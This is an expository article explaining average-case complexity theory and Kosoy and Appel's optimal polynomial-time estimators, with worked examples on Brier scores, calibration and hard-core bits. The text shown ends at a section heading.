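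Average-case complexity theory has to restrict the distributions it considers, because under some of them problems are as hard on average as in the worst case. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) presents a proof that uses Kolmogorov complexity. The distribution gives each string x of length n a probability of roughly 2^(−K(x)) or more, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm for some decidable problem errs with probability at most 1/n³, and let x be the first string of length n on which it errs. Given n, a short program can find x by solving the problem slowly on each string and comparing the results with the algorithm's answers. This describes x in about log n + 2 log log n bits, so x has a probability of at least about 1/(n(log n)²). For large n, that is more than 1/n³, a contradiction, so the algorithm errs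 on only finitely many strings.

Theorists usually consider only samplable distributions, those from which a polynomial-time program with coin tosses can draw questions.

### Why expected time is a poor measure

It seems natural to call an algorithm efficient on average if its expected running time is polynomial. But suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. If all inputs are equally likely, its expected time is about

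n² + 2⁻ⁿ · 2ⁿ = n² + 1

Now suppose that another type of computer needs the square of that number of steps. A slowdown of this kind does not normally affect whether an algorithm counts as efficient. Here the expected time becomes about

n⁴ + 2⁻ⁿ · 2^(2n) = n⁴ + 2ⁿ

For n = 100, the average running time rises from 10,001 steps to more than 10³⁰, although the slow input is as rare as before. The median running time avoids this problem but is too lenient, since an algorithm could take exponential time on 30% of inputs and still have a fast median.

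In 1986, Levin proposed averaging a small power of the running time t instead. An algorithm runs in average polynomial time if, for some ε > 0, the average of t^ε is at most a polynomial in n. With ε = 1/4, the slowed-down algorithm above passes, because the average of t^(1/4) is about

n + 2⁻ⁿ · 2^(n/2) = n + 2^(−n/2)

Squaring the running time only halves the exponent ε that works. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on 30% of inputs fails for every ε > 0, because 0.3 · 2^(εn) grows exponentially.

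An equivalent definition requires the fraction of inputs that take at least T steps to be at most p(n)/T^ε for some polynomial p. Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), interprets this as a contest between a poser of questions and a solver. Suppose that n = 100 and the average of √t is 100. Then at most one question in 10,000 takes 10¹² steps or more, so the poser must draw at least 10,000 questions on average to find one. The solver's time can be much longer than the poser's, but it is at most polynomial in the poser's time.

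### Giving up and making mistakes

An algorithm with average polynomial running time is always right but sometimes slow. Stopping it at a deadline leaves some questions unanswered. This leads to a third equivalent definition, the errorless heuristic scheme, which takes a question and a tolerance δ and runs in time polynomial in n/δ. It either answers correctly or outputs "don't know", and the probability of "don't know" is at most δ. Running the scheme with δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on until it answers gives an algorithm with average polynomial running time.

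AvgP is the class of distributional problems that have such a scheme. It includes the Hamiltonian path problem on random networks.

HeurP is the class of problems with a scheme that has the same limits on time and failure but may give wrong answers instead of admitting ignorance. An example is random 3SAT. A question in this problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the answer is yes if some assignment of true and false to the n variables makes every clause true. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. For a list of 10n independent clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is therefore

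2ⁿ · (7/8)^(10n) ≈ 0.526ⁿ

For n = 100, this is about 10⁻²⁸, so a program that always answers "no" is almost never wrong. If δ is smaller than 0.526ⁿ, the scheme can try all 2ⁿ assignments in the time allowed. But nobody knows an errorless scheme, which would have to prove for most lists that no assignment works.

Another class, Heur_neg P, requires a single polynomial-time algorithm with a negligible probability of error. The program that answers no to every random 3SAT instance also meets this requirement. In general, however, neither HeurP nor Heur_neg P contains the other.

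For one direction, suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes i tosses, ask a question that takes 2ⁱ steps to answer and can't be guessed in fewer. A scheme can solve the questions up to i = log₂(1/δ) and give up on the rest, so the problem is in both AvgP and HeurP. But an algorithm limited to nᶜ steps can only answer questions up to about i = c·log₂n. Harder questions occur with probability about n⁻ᶜ, which is not negligible.

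For the other direction, let the correct answer for an n-bit string be yes if the string is all zeros and the nth computer program halts, and no otherwise. On uniformly random n-bit strings, always answering no has an error of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A scheme for HeurP would have to be right on every n-bit string once δ fell below 2⁻ⁿ, so it would solve the halting problem.

All these classes require algorithms that are nearly always right, whereas Kosoy and Appel's optimal estimators only need to be as good as any other efficient estimator.

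### Reductions and a complete problem

Worst-case theory compares problems through reductions, which efficiently translate each question x of one problem into a question f(x) of another with the same answer. This is not enough for average-case problems. If f translated half of all questions into a single question that the second distribution almost never produces, an algorithm could fail on that question and still do very well on average on the second problem, but it would fail on half the questions of the first.

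Levin therefore added a condition called domination. For some polynomial p and every y, the probability that f(x) equals y must be at most p(n) times the probability of y under the second distribution. If an algorithm for the second problem fails with probability δ, then using it to solve the first problem through the reduction fails with probability at most p(n)·δ. If p(n) is 10,000, a failure rate of one in a billion becomes at most one in 100,000. This bound holds whether the algorithm fails by giving up or by giving a wrong answer, but optimal estimators need a stricter kind of reduction.

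A distributional problem is complete if every other problem in the class reduces to it. In Levin's example, the problem was to decide whether a given row of matching tiles, with letters at their corners, could be extended to a full square. Bogdanov and Trevisan use bounded halting, in which the input consists of a checking program M, a string x and a time limit t. The answer is yes if some certificate makes M accept x within t steps. M and x come from coin tosses, so a particular m-bit x has probability 2⁻ᵐ, up to polynomial factors.

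The obvious reduction from another NP problem to bounded halting keeps x as it is and adds the problem's checking program. This violates domination if, say, a 100-bit string has probability 1/8 in the original problem but about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in bounded halting. Compressing x so that common strings get short codes solves this. The codes come from listing the strings in order and keeping a running total of their probabilities. If the total is 0.5 before x and 0.625 after it, or 0.100 and 0.101 in binary, the code for x is 10, the leading digits the two totals share after the point. Appending a 1 to the code gives 0.101, or 0.625, and x is the string at which the running total first reaches this number.

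A string with probability 2⁻ʲ gets a code of at most j bits, plus one bit to mark the type of code. Coin tosses produce the code with probability at least 2⁻ʲ, up to polynomial factors, so domination holds. The reduction also replaces M with a program that recovers x from its code before checking certificates. If bounded halting is easy on average, so is every NP problem whose distribution allows this compression.

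### From computable to samplable distributions

The compression requires an efficient way to calculate the running totals. Distributions that allow this are called polynomial-time computable, and all of them are samplable. The converse fails if pseudorandom generators exist. A generator's outputs are easy to sample, but anyone who could efficiently calculate a string's probability under the generator could tell its outputs from random strings, because almost all random strings have probability 0 under it.

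Impagliazzo and Levin extended the completeness result to all samplable distributions in 1990. If bounded halting with uniformly random inputs is easy on average for randomised algorithms, so is every NP problem with a samplable distribution. The proof can't simply replace an instance x with the uniformly random coin tosses that the sampler used to produce it, because the sampler may be a one-way function, which would make the coin tosses infeasible to recover from x.

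Their simpler proof uses random hash functions as codes. At most 2ʲ strings can have a probability of 2⁻ʲ or more, so a hash of slightly more than j bits usually distinguishes x from the others. The reduction cannot calculate j, so it tries every possible value. To make this work, it looks for certificates instead of yes-or-no answers. An earlier theorem by Shai Ben-David and co-authors shows that if deciding yes or no is easy on average, so is finding certificates.

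The name DistNP can refer to either class. *Notes on Levin’s Theory of Average-Case* uses it for NP problems with computable distributions, while Hirahara uses it for those with samplable distributions. The rest of this section follows Hirahara's usage.

*Average Case Completeness* (Gurevich, 1991) gives further complete problems and proves a limit on deterministic reductions. The theory still has few results on problems such as random 3SAT, whose question and distribution are both natural. In the known complete problems, the question, the distribution, or both tend to be artificial.

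### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo describes five worlds that are consistent with what mathematicians have proved. He illustrates them with the schoolteacher who told the young Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. In Impagliazzo's version, the teacher, Grouse, wants revenge and needs a question that Gauss cannot answer but whose answer Grouse can later present.

| World | What holds there | Can Grouse make hard questions with known answers? |
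|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | No, because NP has no hard questions |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | No, finding a hard question takes almost as long as answering it |
| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | No, he can make hard questions but cannot answer them |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Yes |
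| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Yes, and he can share the answer with a pupil by talking in front of Gauss |

In Impagliazzo's Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, so the teacher Grouse might need a week to find a question that takes his student Gauss a day. A bounded predictor could correctly answer 0 or 1 to almost every question drawn from a samplable distribution over instances of an NP problem. P ≠ NP alone therefore does not guarantee that a predictor needs intermediate probabilities for such problems.

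Heuristica can still differ from Algorithmica in practice, because the answer to one question often leads to the next. Suppose that answering a question takes twice as long as producing it, and that the time to produce it includes all the earlier work. If the first question takes time T to produce, the second takes 3T, the third 9T and the tenth 19,683T.

In Pessiland, a program can produce hard questions from random bits, but it cannot produce the answers along with them. If it could, Gauss could use the fact that one-way functions do not exist there to find random bits that produce a given question, then run the program on those bits to get the answer. Being able to invert functions also makes some kinds of learning from examples easy. In Minicrypt, Grouse picks a random x, computes f(x) for a one-way function f and asks for an input that gives this value.

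Impagliazzo does not guess which world is the real one. According to the blog post *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), most computer scientists would choose Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

### From worst-case to average-case hardness

Ruling out Heuristica requires proving that if P ≠ NP, some problem in DistNP is hard on average. Theorists have had more success connecting different degrees of average-case hardness. If every efficient program errs on at least 10% of a problem's questions, guessing whether the number of yes answers among 20 independent questions is odd should be much harder than answering one. With independent errors at a rate of 10%, the success rate would be (1 + 0.8²⁰)/2, or about 50.6%.

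This combined question may not be in NP, but Ryan O'Donnell found combinations that are. He proved in 2002 that if every polynomial-time program with polynomial advice errs on a 1/poly(n) fraction of inputs to some NP problem, then there is another NP problem on which every such program has an error rate of at least 1/2 − 1/n^0.33, close to that of random guessing.

Going from the worst case to the average case is harder. Miklós Ajtai did this in 1996 for certain lattice problems, but nobody has shown that those problems are NP-complete. For NP-complete problems, Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that one common method almost certainly fails, because its success would make the polynomial hierarchy (PH) collapse, contrary to a standard conjecture. The method queries an average-case algorithm without examining its code, and chooses all the queries in advance. PH extends NP to questions with any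 fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all".

Hirahara avoids this barrier by using the code and running time of the hypothetical average-case algorithm. Two of his three theorems conclude that a class is not contained in AvgP:

- If some problem in UP has no algorithm that runs in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, then DistNP is not contained in AvgP. UP consists of the NP problems in which every yes answer has exactly one certificate.
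- If some problem in PH has no algorithm that runs in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, then DistPH, the class of PH problems with samplable distributions, is not contained in AvgP.
- If some problem in NP has no algorithm that runs in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, then DistNP has a problem with no average-polynomial-time algorithm whose running time can be bounded in advance. The bound must itself take only polynomial time to calculate for each question.

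These hypotheses are much stronger than P ≠ NP. If the constant in the exponent is 1, the time limit for n = 1,000 is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The third theorem applies to all of NP, but its conclusion is weaker than average-case hardness in Levin's sense because it does not rule out algorithms whose slow inputs cannot be recognised quickly.

Goldberg, Kabanets and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity with Applications to Average-Case Complexity*, summarise a version of the proof. If all problems one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy are easy on average, then every yes-instance of an NP problem has a certificate that an O(n/log n)-bit program can print from the instance within 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. Trying all such programs solves the problem in the worst case.

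The time bound comes from composing the average-case algorithm with itself about ε·log n times. If each round squares the size, it grows from n to n^(n^ε), which is less than 2^(n/log n) for small ε and large n.

Hirahara's proof does not carry over to randomised algorithms, because their coin tosses have no short description. Goldberg, Kabanets and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the length of a program that also receives a public random string. They prove that if randomised algorithms solve DistNP on average without undetected errors, then randomised algorithms can solve every UP problem in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. The corresponding result holds for PH.

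*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) identifies exactly what is missing for PH. It considers the problem of recognising strings that a program of at most s bits can print within t steps, where programs may consult a solver for a problem in PH. In the standard version, the algorithm only has to tell these strings from those that need a noticeably longer program even with poly(t) steps. In the mild version, the longer time limit is only t + poly(n). For example, if n is 1,000 and t is a million, the longer limit might be t² (a trillion steps) in the standard version and t + n² (two million steps) in the mild one.

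The standard version is easy exactly when PH is easy on average, and the mild version is easy exactly when PH is easy in the worst case. Proving that PH is easy in the worst case if it is easy on average is therefore equivalent to proving that the mild version has an efficient algorithm if the standard version does.

Goldberg, Hu and colleagues also construct an oracle, which answers certain questions in a single step. When algorithms can use it, the standard version is easy but the mild version is hard. Any proof that easiness of the standard version implies easiness of the mild one must therefore use an argument that fails when algorithms have access to this oracle.

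## Optimal polynomial-time estimators defined

Average-case complexity theory studies whether an efficient algorithm can answer almost every question correctly. When none can, Kosoy and Appel ask which efficient predictor has the lowest Brier score. They base their definition on a fact about conditional probability, which they introduce using the example of a predictor that has unlimited time but sees only part of its input.

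### Seeing only part of the input

Suppose that someone draws a whole number x at random from 1 to 12 and reveals only whether it is odd or even. A predictor has to give the probability that x is prime. Four of the six odd numbers are prime (3, 5, 7 and 11), so the conditional probability is 2/3 if x is odd. Only one of the six even numbers, 2, is prime, so the probability is 1/6 if x is even. The table compares this answer with three others.

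| Predictor | Answer if odd | Answer if even | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the parity | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.243 |
| Gives the conditional probability | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.181 |
| Is a little more extreme | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.192 |
| Rounds to certainty | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |

In general, let f(x) be the true answer, P the conditional probability given the summary, and Q any other predictor that uses only the summary. Then

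E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²]

where E denotes the average over x. The identity holds because Q − P is constant among the odd numbers and among the even ones, while the error P − f averages zero in each group. Any departure from P therefore raises the score, by 0.011 in the third row of the table.

The answer also depends on how x is drawn. If 9 came up ten times as often as each of the other numbers, the conditional probability for odd numbers would fall from 2/3 to 4/15.

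The identity characterises P, without mentioning conditional probability, as the function with the smallest squared error among those that use only the summary. Kosoy and Appel keep this characterisation but replace "uses only the summary" with "runs in polynomial time". There may be no best polynomial-time predictor, since a longer program can always store a few more answers, so they allow a small shortfall.

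### The definition

A distributional estimation problem consists of a probability distribution Dₖ over strings for each size parameter k, and a bounded function f that gives the true answer for each string. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 or 0. The answer can also be a quantity, such as the fraction of assignments that satisfy a list of clauses, in which case the predictor estimates its expected value.

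An efficient predictor receives k, a question x, some random bits and the advice for k. It must answer within a time polynomial in k, whatever x is. A predictor P with bounded answers is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every efficient predictor Q, there is a permitted shortfall ε such that for all k

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k)

The averages are over questions drawn from Dₖ and over the predictors' random bits. The shortfall ε may depend on Q. For example, a Q that stores the answers to every question up to size 1,000 may be much more accurate than P on those sizes, as long as its advantage shrinks fast enough at larger sizes.

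The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) partly funded the work. MIRI's announcement of the theory, *New paper*, notes that an optimal estimator assigns probabilities to a family of questions rather than to an isolated question.

The definition of an optimal polynomial-time estimator relaxes the definition of the class Heur_neg P. A yes-or-no problem belongs to this class exactly when some efficient predictor has a negligible Brier score on it. Kosoy and Appel call such a predictor perfect. An optimal estimator may have a large Brier score, as long as no efficient predictor has an appreciably better one.

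Although the distribution is part of the problem, an optimal estimator remains optimal under some changes to it. Suppose an efficient rule keeps one question in 100. If a competitor beat P on the kept questions, a predictor that used the competitor's answers on those and P's on the rest would beat P on the original problem by a hundredth as much. So if P is within 0.0001 of the best score on all questions, it is within 0.01 on the kept ones. Kosoy and Appel prove a similar result for rules that give the questions different weights, provided predictors may use enough advice.

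### How much randomness, advice and shortfall

The definition leaves open how many random bits and how much advice the predictors may use. Kosoy and Appel specify each amount with a growth space, a set of functions of k that serve as limits. The set must contain zero, the sum of any two of its members, and every function smaller than one of its members. No member may grow faster than a polynomial. Advice is usually limited to zero bits, a constant number of bits, a multiple of log k bits, or polynomially many bits. Because sums stay within the set, a program that runs two permitted predictors is also permitted.

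The number of random bits must be efficiently computable from k and the advice. Without this rule, a predictor could obtain advice by counting its random bits. For example, an odd number could mean that the kth computer program halts.

Advice can replace random bits. A randomised predictor's Brier score is an average over its coin tosses, so at least one sequence of tosses scores at least as well as the average, and the advice can contain that sequence. Kosoy and Appel use this to show that an estimator remains optimal even if its competitors get extra random bits, up to the permitted length of the advice.

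MIRI compares advice to an infinitely long source code. According to its announcement, Kosoy allows advice because optimal estimators without it are known to exist only in very special cases.

A fall space is a set of permitted shortfalls. It contains the sum of any two of its members and every function smaller than a member, and it must include at least one function of the form 2^(−h), where h is a polynomial. The table gives three examples.

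| Permitted shortfall | A function that qualifies | A function that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 2⁻ᵏ | k⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| At most a constant times 1/k | 50/k | 1/√k |
| Small on a weighted average over k | 1/log k | 1/log log k |

The weighted average applies to problems with two parameters, J for the size of the question and k for the computing resources. The questions stay the same as k grows, so a predictor can improve its answers with more time, as the estimate for the licence plate improved with more trial division. For some constant M and polynomial p, the shortfall must satisfy

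Σ ε(J, k)/(k·log k) ≤ M·log log p(J), summed over k = 2, 3, 4, …

With logarithms to base 2, the weights 1/(k·log k) between k = a and k = a² add up to about 0.48 for any large a, so each such range has about the same total weight. If the shortfall stayed at 0.1 from a to a², it would add about 0.048 to the sum. The sum is bounded for a given J, so this can happen only a limited number of times. But the condition does not determine at which values of k the estimator is close to optimal.

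### Tests that predict the errors

In the example with the numbers from 1 to 12, the error P − f averages zero among the odd numbers and among the even ones. Someone who knows only the parity therefore cannot predict whether P will be too high or too low. Kosoy and Appel's orthogonality condition extends this property to efficient algorithms.

A test S is an efficient algorithm that receives the question x and the prediction P(x) and outputs a number between −1 and 1. (Kosoy and Appel allow any bounded range, which changes only constant factors.) P satisfies the orthogonality condition if, for every test S, the quantity

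|E[(P − f)·S]|

is a permitted shortfall. They describe the condition as a game against an adversary who looks at each prediction and then tries to say whether it is too high or too low. Seeing the prediction matters when P uses random bits, because the test could not otherwise know which answer P gave.

The name comes from geometry. If we treat functions as vectors and E[f·g] as the inner product of f and g, the Brier score is a squared distance. The line from a point to the nearest point of a plane meets the plane at a right angle. Likewise, if P is the efficient predictor nearest to f, its error should be at right angles to every efficient test. The efficient predictors do not form an exact plane, so Kosoy and Appel prove each direction of the connection separately.

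The proof that orthogonality implies optimality is short. For any competitor Q,

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] + 2·E[(Q − P)(P − f)]

The second term on the right cannot be negative. The difference Q − P is a test, since an efficient algorithm can run Q on the question and subtract P's prediction, which it receives as input. The size of the last term is therefore at most a permitted shortfall, and Q cannot beat P by more than that. This direction needs no extra advice.

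For the converse, suppose that a test S correlates with the error, so that E[(P − f)·S] = δ for some positive δ. Subtracting δ·S from each prediction gives a new predictor, whose Brier score is

E[(P − δS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2δ² + δ²·E[S²]

Since S² is at most 1, the score falls by at least δ². A correlation of 0.1 lowers it by at least 0.01.

For example, take the predictor that gives 24% to every number that passes the tests by 2, 3 and 5. Let S be 1 for multiples of 7 and 0 for all other numbers. A seventh of the numbers are multiples of 7, and almost none of those are prime, so δ is 0.24/7, about 0.034. Subtracting 0.034 from the predictions for multiples of 7 lowers the Brier score by 0.0022, which is more than the guaranteed 0.0012.

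### The square root and the extra advice

If P is optimal with shortfall ε, the correction can lower P's score by at most ε, so δ² ≤ ε and δ ≤ √ε. An estimator that is optimal up to a multiple of 1/k therefore satisfies the orthogonality condition only up to a multiple of 1/√k.

This loss is unavoidable. If a predictor satisfies the orthogonality condition exactly, adding 0.01 to all its answers raises its Brier score by only 0.0001, so it is still optimal to within 0.0001. But the test that always outputs 1 now has a correlation of 0.01 with the error.

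The correction also needs advice, because the sign and size of δ can change with k while the corrected predictor has to be a single program. One bit gives the sign. The size can be rounded down to a power of 1/2, so the advice needs to contain only the exponent. For δ = 0.1, the rounded size is 1/16, the exponent is 4, and the corrected score falls by at least 0.0086 instead of 0.01. Even for a correlation of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the exponent takes seven bits. Advice of logarithmic length is always enough for this theorem.

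Neither drawback arises when the permitted shortfall is negligible. The square root of a negligible function is also negligible. The advice is unnecessary because a correlation that is not negligible must exceed 1/kᵈ in absolute value for some fixed d and infinitely many k, and it has the same sign at infinitely many of those k. A fixed program can then correct every prediction by S/kᵈ in the appropriate direction. At those values of k, this lowers the score by at least 1/k²ᵈ, which contradicts optimality even if the correction raises the score at other values of k.

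### A settled answer with probability 1/2

Kosoy and Appel's basic example uses a one-to-one one-way function g with a hard-core bit b(x). For each k, the predictor receives g(x) for a randomly drawn x and must estimate b(x). They prove that the constant answer 1/2 is an optimal estimator with negligible shortfall.

The licence plate can illustrate such a question. Someone multiplies two secret primes to get N = 7,614,829. She chooses 4,000,000, which is a square modulo N, and squares it modulo N to get 3,053,873. She shows a friend N and 3,053,873 and asks whether the number she squared is odd or even. The two numbers determine the answer, "even", because only one square root of 3,053,873 modulo N is itself a square modulo N. The friend can factor this N and work out the answer, but for large N the parity is a hard-core bit if factoring is hard.

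A predictor that always answers 1/2 has a Brier score of exactly 1/4. Suppose that an efficient predictor Q, with answers between 0 and 1, has a score of 1/4 − η. It can be turned into a method of guessing the bit by guessing 1 with probability Q and 0 otherwise. This guess is wrong with probability E|Q − b|. Since an average is never larger than the square root of the average square,

E|Q − b| ≤ √(1/4 − η) ≤ 1/2 − η

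For example, an estimator with a Brier score of 0.24 would give a guess that is right at least 51% of the time. By the definition of a hard-core bit, no efficient guess can be right with probability more than negligibly above 1/2, so η must be negligible.

The orthogonality condition gives the same result directly. Let a test S output 1 when it guesses that the bit b is 0, and −1 when it guesses 1. The product (1/2 − b)·S is then 1/2 for each right guess and −1/2 for each wrong one. Its average is the probability of guessing correctly minus 1/2, which the definition of a hard-core bit limits.

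If the bit is hard to guess even with advice of polynomial length, 1/2 is also optimal among predictors with that much advice.

The theorem requires g to be one-to-one because otherwise two inputs with different bits could give the same g(x), and the question would have no single answer. Kosoy and Appel state in their overview that the existence of one-way functions is enough for examples of this kind, but the theorem they cite covers only one-to-one functions.

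They regard optimal estimators as complementary to pseudorandomness, because a pseudorandom process produces apparent randomness and an optimal estimator gives the expected values of that randomness.

### Why the bet on primality does not fit

The introductory bet on whether a number is prime is not an instance of the theory, because a polynomial-time algorithm can test primality. That algorithm is one of the competitors and has a Brier score of 0, so an optimal estimator for primality must have a score no larger than the permitted shortfall ε.

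Its answers, rounded to 0 or 1, must then be nearly always right. A rounded answer can be wrong only if the original was at least 1/2 away from the truth, which makes its squared error at least 1/4. The rounded answers are therefore wrong with probability at most 4ε. The friend's method from the bet does not achieve this when the shortfall must be negligible. About 1.6/k of large k-digit numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime, and a predictor that gives each of them this probability has a Brier score of about 1.6/k on them. This score tends to 0 too slowly to be negligible, even with trial division by a few more primes.

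Kosoy and Appel acknowledge this in a footnote. They suggest, but do not develop, a version that limits predictors to the smaller class NC, the problems that a computer with polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input's length. That version would allow answers such as 24% only if primality has no accurate test in NC, and even then someone would have to prove that no permitted predictor does better than the proposed one.

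The question about 3,053,873 avoids the problem because it depends on factoring, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The theory can therefore treat two bets on the same plate very differently. For large numbers of the same kind, an optimal estimator must be almost certain whether N is prime, but it can answer 1/2 for the parity of the hidden root.

### Squared error and false certainty

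Kosoy and Appel write that squared error is the only scoring rule that is proper for arbitrary expected values. This is too strong. If φ is any smooth, strictly convex function, the score

φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)·(y − q)

for a prediction q and a true value y also has its lowest average when q is the expected value of y. Squared error is the case φ(y) = y². Its particular advantage for this theory is that it behaves like a squared distance, which both proofs about orthogonality use.

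Squared error also penalizes misplaced certainty only lightly. An estimator can answer exactly 1 when the truth is 0, or the reverse, and still be optimal if the frequency of these mistakes is negligible in k. Making them on one question in a million adds only 0.000001 to the Brier score. An optimal estimator's prediction of 1 therefore does not guarantee that the answer is yes. Predictions may also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, though moving them to the nearer end never makes the score worse.

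A logarithmic score would penalize false certainty much more severely. The penalty is log(1/q) when a predictor gives probability q to the outcome that occurs, so a single outcome with q = 0 makes the average infinite. Kosoy and Appel mention a logarithmic error as a possible remedy but do not pursue it because it creates other difficulties.

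## How optimal estimators obey the laws of probability

A low Brier score does not by itself make a predictor's answers behave like probabilities. Kosoy and Appel therefore prove that optimal estimators approximately obey the laws of probability, with an error that shrinks as the size parameter k grows. Most of these laws hold only under certain conditions, for instance on the amount of advice or on how rare an event may be.

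### Calibration

Suppose an optimal estimator gives a quarter of all questions a probability between 70% and 80%. About 70% to 80% of those questions should then have the answer yes. In general, let α be the share of questions whose answers lie between a and b. The frequency of truth among them lies between

a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α)

where ε is a permitted shortfall. If ε is 0.0001 and α is 1/4, the square root is 0.02, so the frequency is between 68% and 82%.

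The proof works by correcting the predictor's average error. If its answers in the interval are too high by β on average, subtracting β from each of them lowers the overall Brier score by αβ², where α is the probability that an answer falls in the interval. No efficient competitor can beat an optimal estimator by more than ε, so β is at most √(ε/α).

Answers in the interval must not be too rare, because mistakes on a small share of questions hardly affect the score. If only one question in 10,000 gets an answer between 70% and 80%, α is 0.0001 and the permitted error is 1, which allows any frequency.

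As in the proof of the orthogonality condition, the correction needs advice because the bias can change with k. The theorem assumes enough advice to write down a number to within a permitted error, which takes about log k bits if the permitted shortfall is a multiple of 1/k. The orthogonality condition also implies calibration, since "the answer lies between a and b" is an efficient test. But deriving orthogonality from optimality introduces a square root, so this route gives a weaker bound on the bias, √ε/α, which is 0.04 in the example instead of 0.02.

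When a = b and the estimator outputs exactly that value often enough, the theorem gives an approximate version of what *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls perfect calibration.

### Changing the weights of the questions

To prove that an optimal estimator P stays optimal when an efficient algorithm reweights the questions, Kosoy and Appel compare P with a family of mixed predictors. Suppose the new weights are 1, 2 and 3, and a competitor Q seems to do better than P under them. For each threshold t = 1, 2, 3, a mixed predictor uses Q's answers on questions with weight t or more and P's answers on the rest. A question with weight 3 gets Q's answer at all three thresholds, and one with weight 1 gets it only once. Adding up the three comparisons therefore counts each question a number of times equal to its weight.

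P's error exceeds each mixed predictor's error by at most ε, so the weighted total of these differences is at most 3ε. Dividing this total by the average weight gives the new shortfall. If ε is 0.0001 and the average weight is 1.5, the new shortfall is at most 0.0003/1.5 = 0.0002. The weights need not be whole numbers. The advice stores the threshold.

The restriction to efficient weights is essential. In the example with the hidden square root, the estimator receives 3,053,873 and must estimate whether the root is odd or even. For large numbers like this, 1/2 is the best efficient answer. If someone removed every question with an odd root, "even" would always be right and the answer 1/2 would score 0.25 instead of 0. Someone who knew the factors of N could remove these questions, but an efficient algorithm given only the squares could not.

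### Exclusive events

If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. For estimators P₁ and P₂ that satisfy the orthogonality condition, P₁ + P₂ satisfies it too, for the question whether either event holds. The proof takes one line:

E[(P₁ + P₂ − f₁ − f₂)·S] = E[(P₁ − f₁)·S] + E[(P₂ − f₂)·S]

Both terms on the right are permitted shortfalls for every efficient test S. The same argument works for any fixed weighted sum of quantities, and the events need not be exclusive if the aim is to estimate the sum of their truth values.

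The argument uses the orthogonality condition rather than Brier scores directly, because the score of a sum depends on how the errors combine. For example, an estimate of 1/2 has a score of 0.25 for both "the root is odd" and "the root is even". Adding the two estimates gives 1 for "the root is odd or even", which has a score of 0 because the errors cancel. But adding the estimate for "odd" to itself doubles the error, so the score for estimating twice the truth value is 1. If we know only that an estimator is optimal, we must therefore first show that it satisfies the orthogonality condition, which introduces the square root and the logarithmic advice described earlier.

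### Events that are independent for an efficient observer

Multiplying the probabilities of two events gives the probability that both happen only if the events are independent. For example, if the probability that the root is odd is 1/2, then the probability of "the root is odd and the root is odd" is also 1/2, not 1/4. Mathematical statements can't be independent in the usual sense, since each is simply true or false, so Kosoy and Appel instead describe a situation in which knowing the answer to one question doesn't help an efficient algorithm answer another.

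The simplest case has two questions, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently. An efficient program must be able to generate questions like x₁, and questions like x₂ with unbiased estimates of their answers. The paper compares the second requirement to an exam whose examiner knows the answers but couldn't have worked them out from the questions. Hidden roots meet this requirement because anyone can choose a root, note whether it is odd and then square it. If P₁ and P₂ satisfy the orthogonality condition for the separate questions, P₁·P₂ satisfies it for the question of whether both answers are yes. For two hidden roots, this gives a probability of 1/4 that both are odd.

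The proof splits the error of the product into two parts:

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = P₁·(P₂ − f₂) + (P₁ − f₁)·f₂

The first part cannot correlate with a test S, because P₁·S is itself an efficient test of P₂. The second part is harder, because the corresponding test of P₁ is f₂·S, and the true answer f₂ may be infeasible to compute. But the test can replace x₂ and its true answer with a fresh second question and an estimate of its answer, without changing the average. This gives an efficient test of P₁, so the second part is also a permitted shortfall.

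The general theorem covers questions that are not two separate strings. It allows the first answer to depend on only part of the information in x, provided an efficient program can take that part and draw a matching x together with an estimate of the second answer. The program may use random advice. When the two questions are drawn separately and the advice is long enough to hold a question and an accurate record of its answer, the advice can contain randomly drawn examples, so the requirements are always met. This does not work in general, because the advice does not depend on the part of x that the example has to match.

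The product rule also says how to estimate whether the number of yes answers among several questions is odd. Write each answer as −1 for yes and 1 for no. The product of these numbers is −1 exactly when the number of yes answers is odd. If the optimal probability of yes on question i is Pᵢ, the optimal estimate of its number is 1 − 2Pᵢ. The probability of an odd total for t questions is therefore

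(1 − (1 − 2P₁)·(1 − 2P₂)·…·(1 − 2Pₜ))/2

If 20 independent questions each have a constant probability p = 10% of a yes answer, the probability of an odd number of yes answers is 49.4%. If a single question has p = 1/2, the product of the factors 1 − 2p is 0, so the probability of an odd number is 1/2, however predictable the other answers are.

Yao's XOR lemma concerns the same combined question, whether an odd number of the t answers are yes. Roughly, if every efficient program with advice errs on at least 10% of single questions, none can answer the combined question correctly much more than (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2 of the time. The lemma assumes only this minimum error rate on single questions, and it allows t to grow with k. The product rule requires optimal estimators and samplers, and repeating it covers only a fixed number of questions. However, it gives a probability for each set of questions,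 and it also applies to whether all the answers are yes. Kosoy and Appel note the resemblance but leave a closer comparison for later.

### Translating one problem into another

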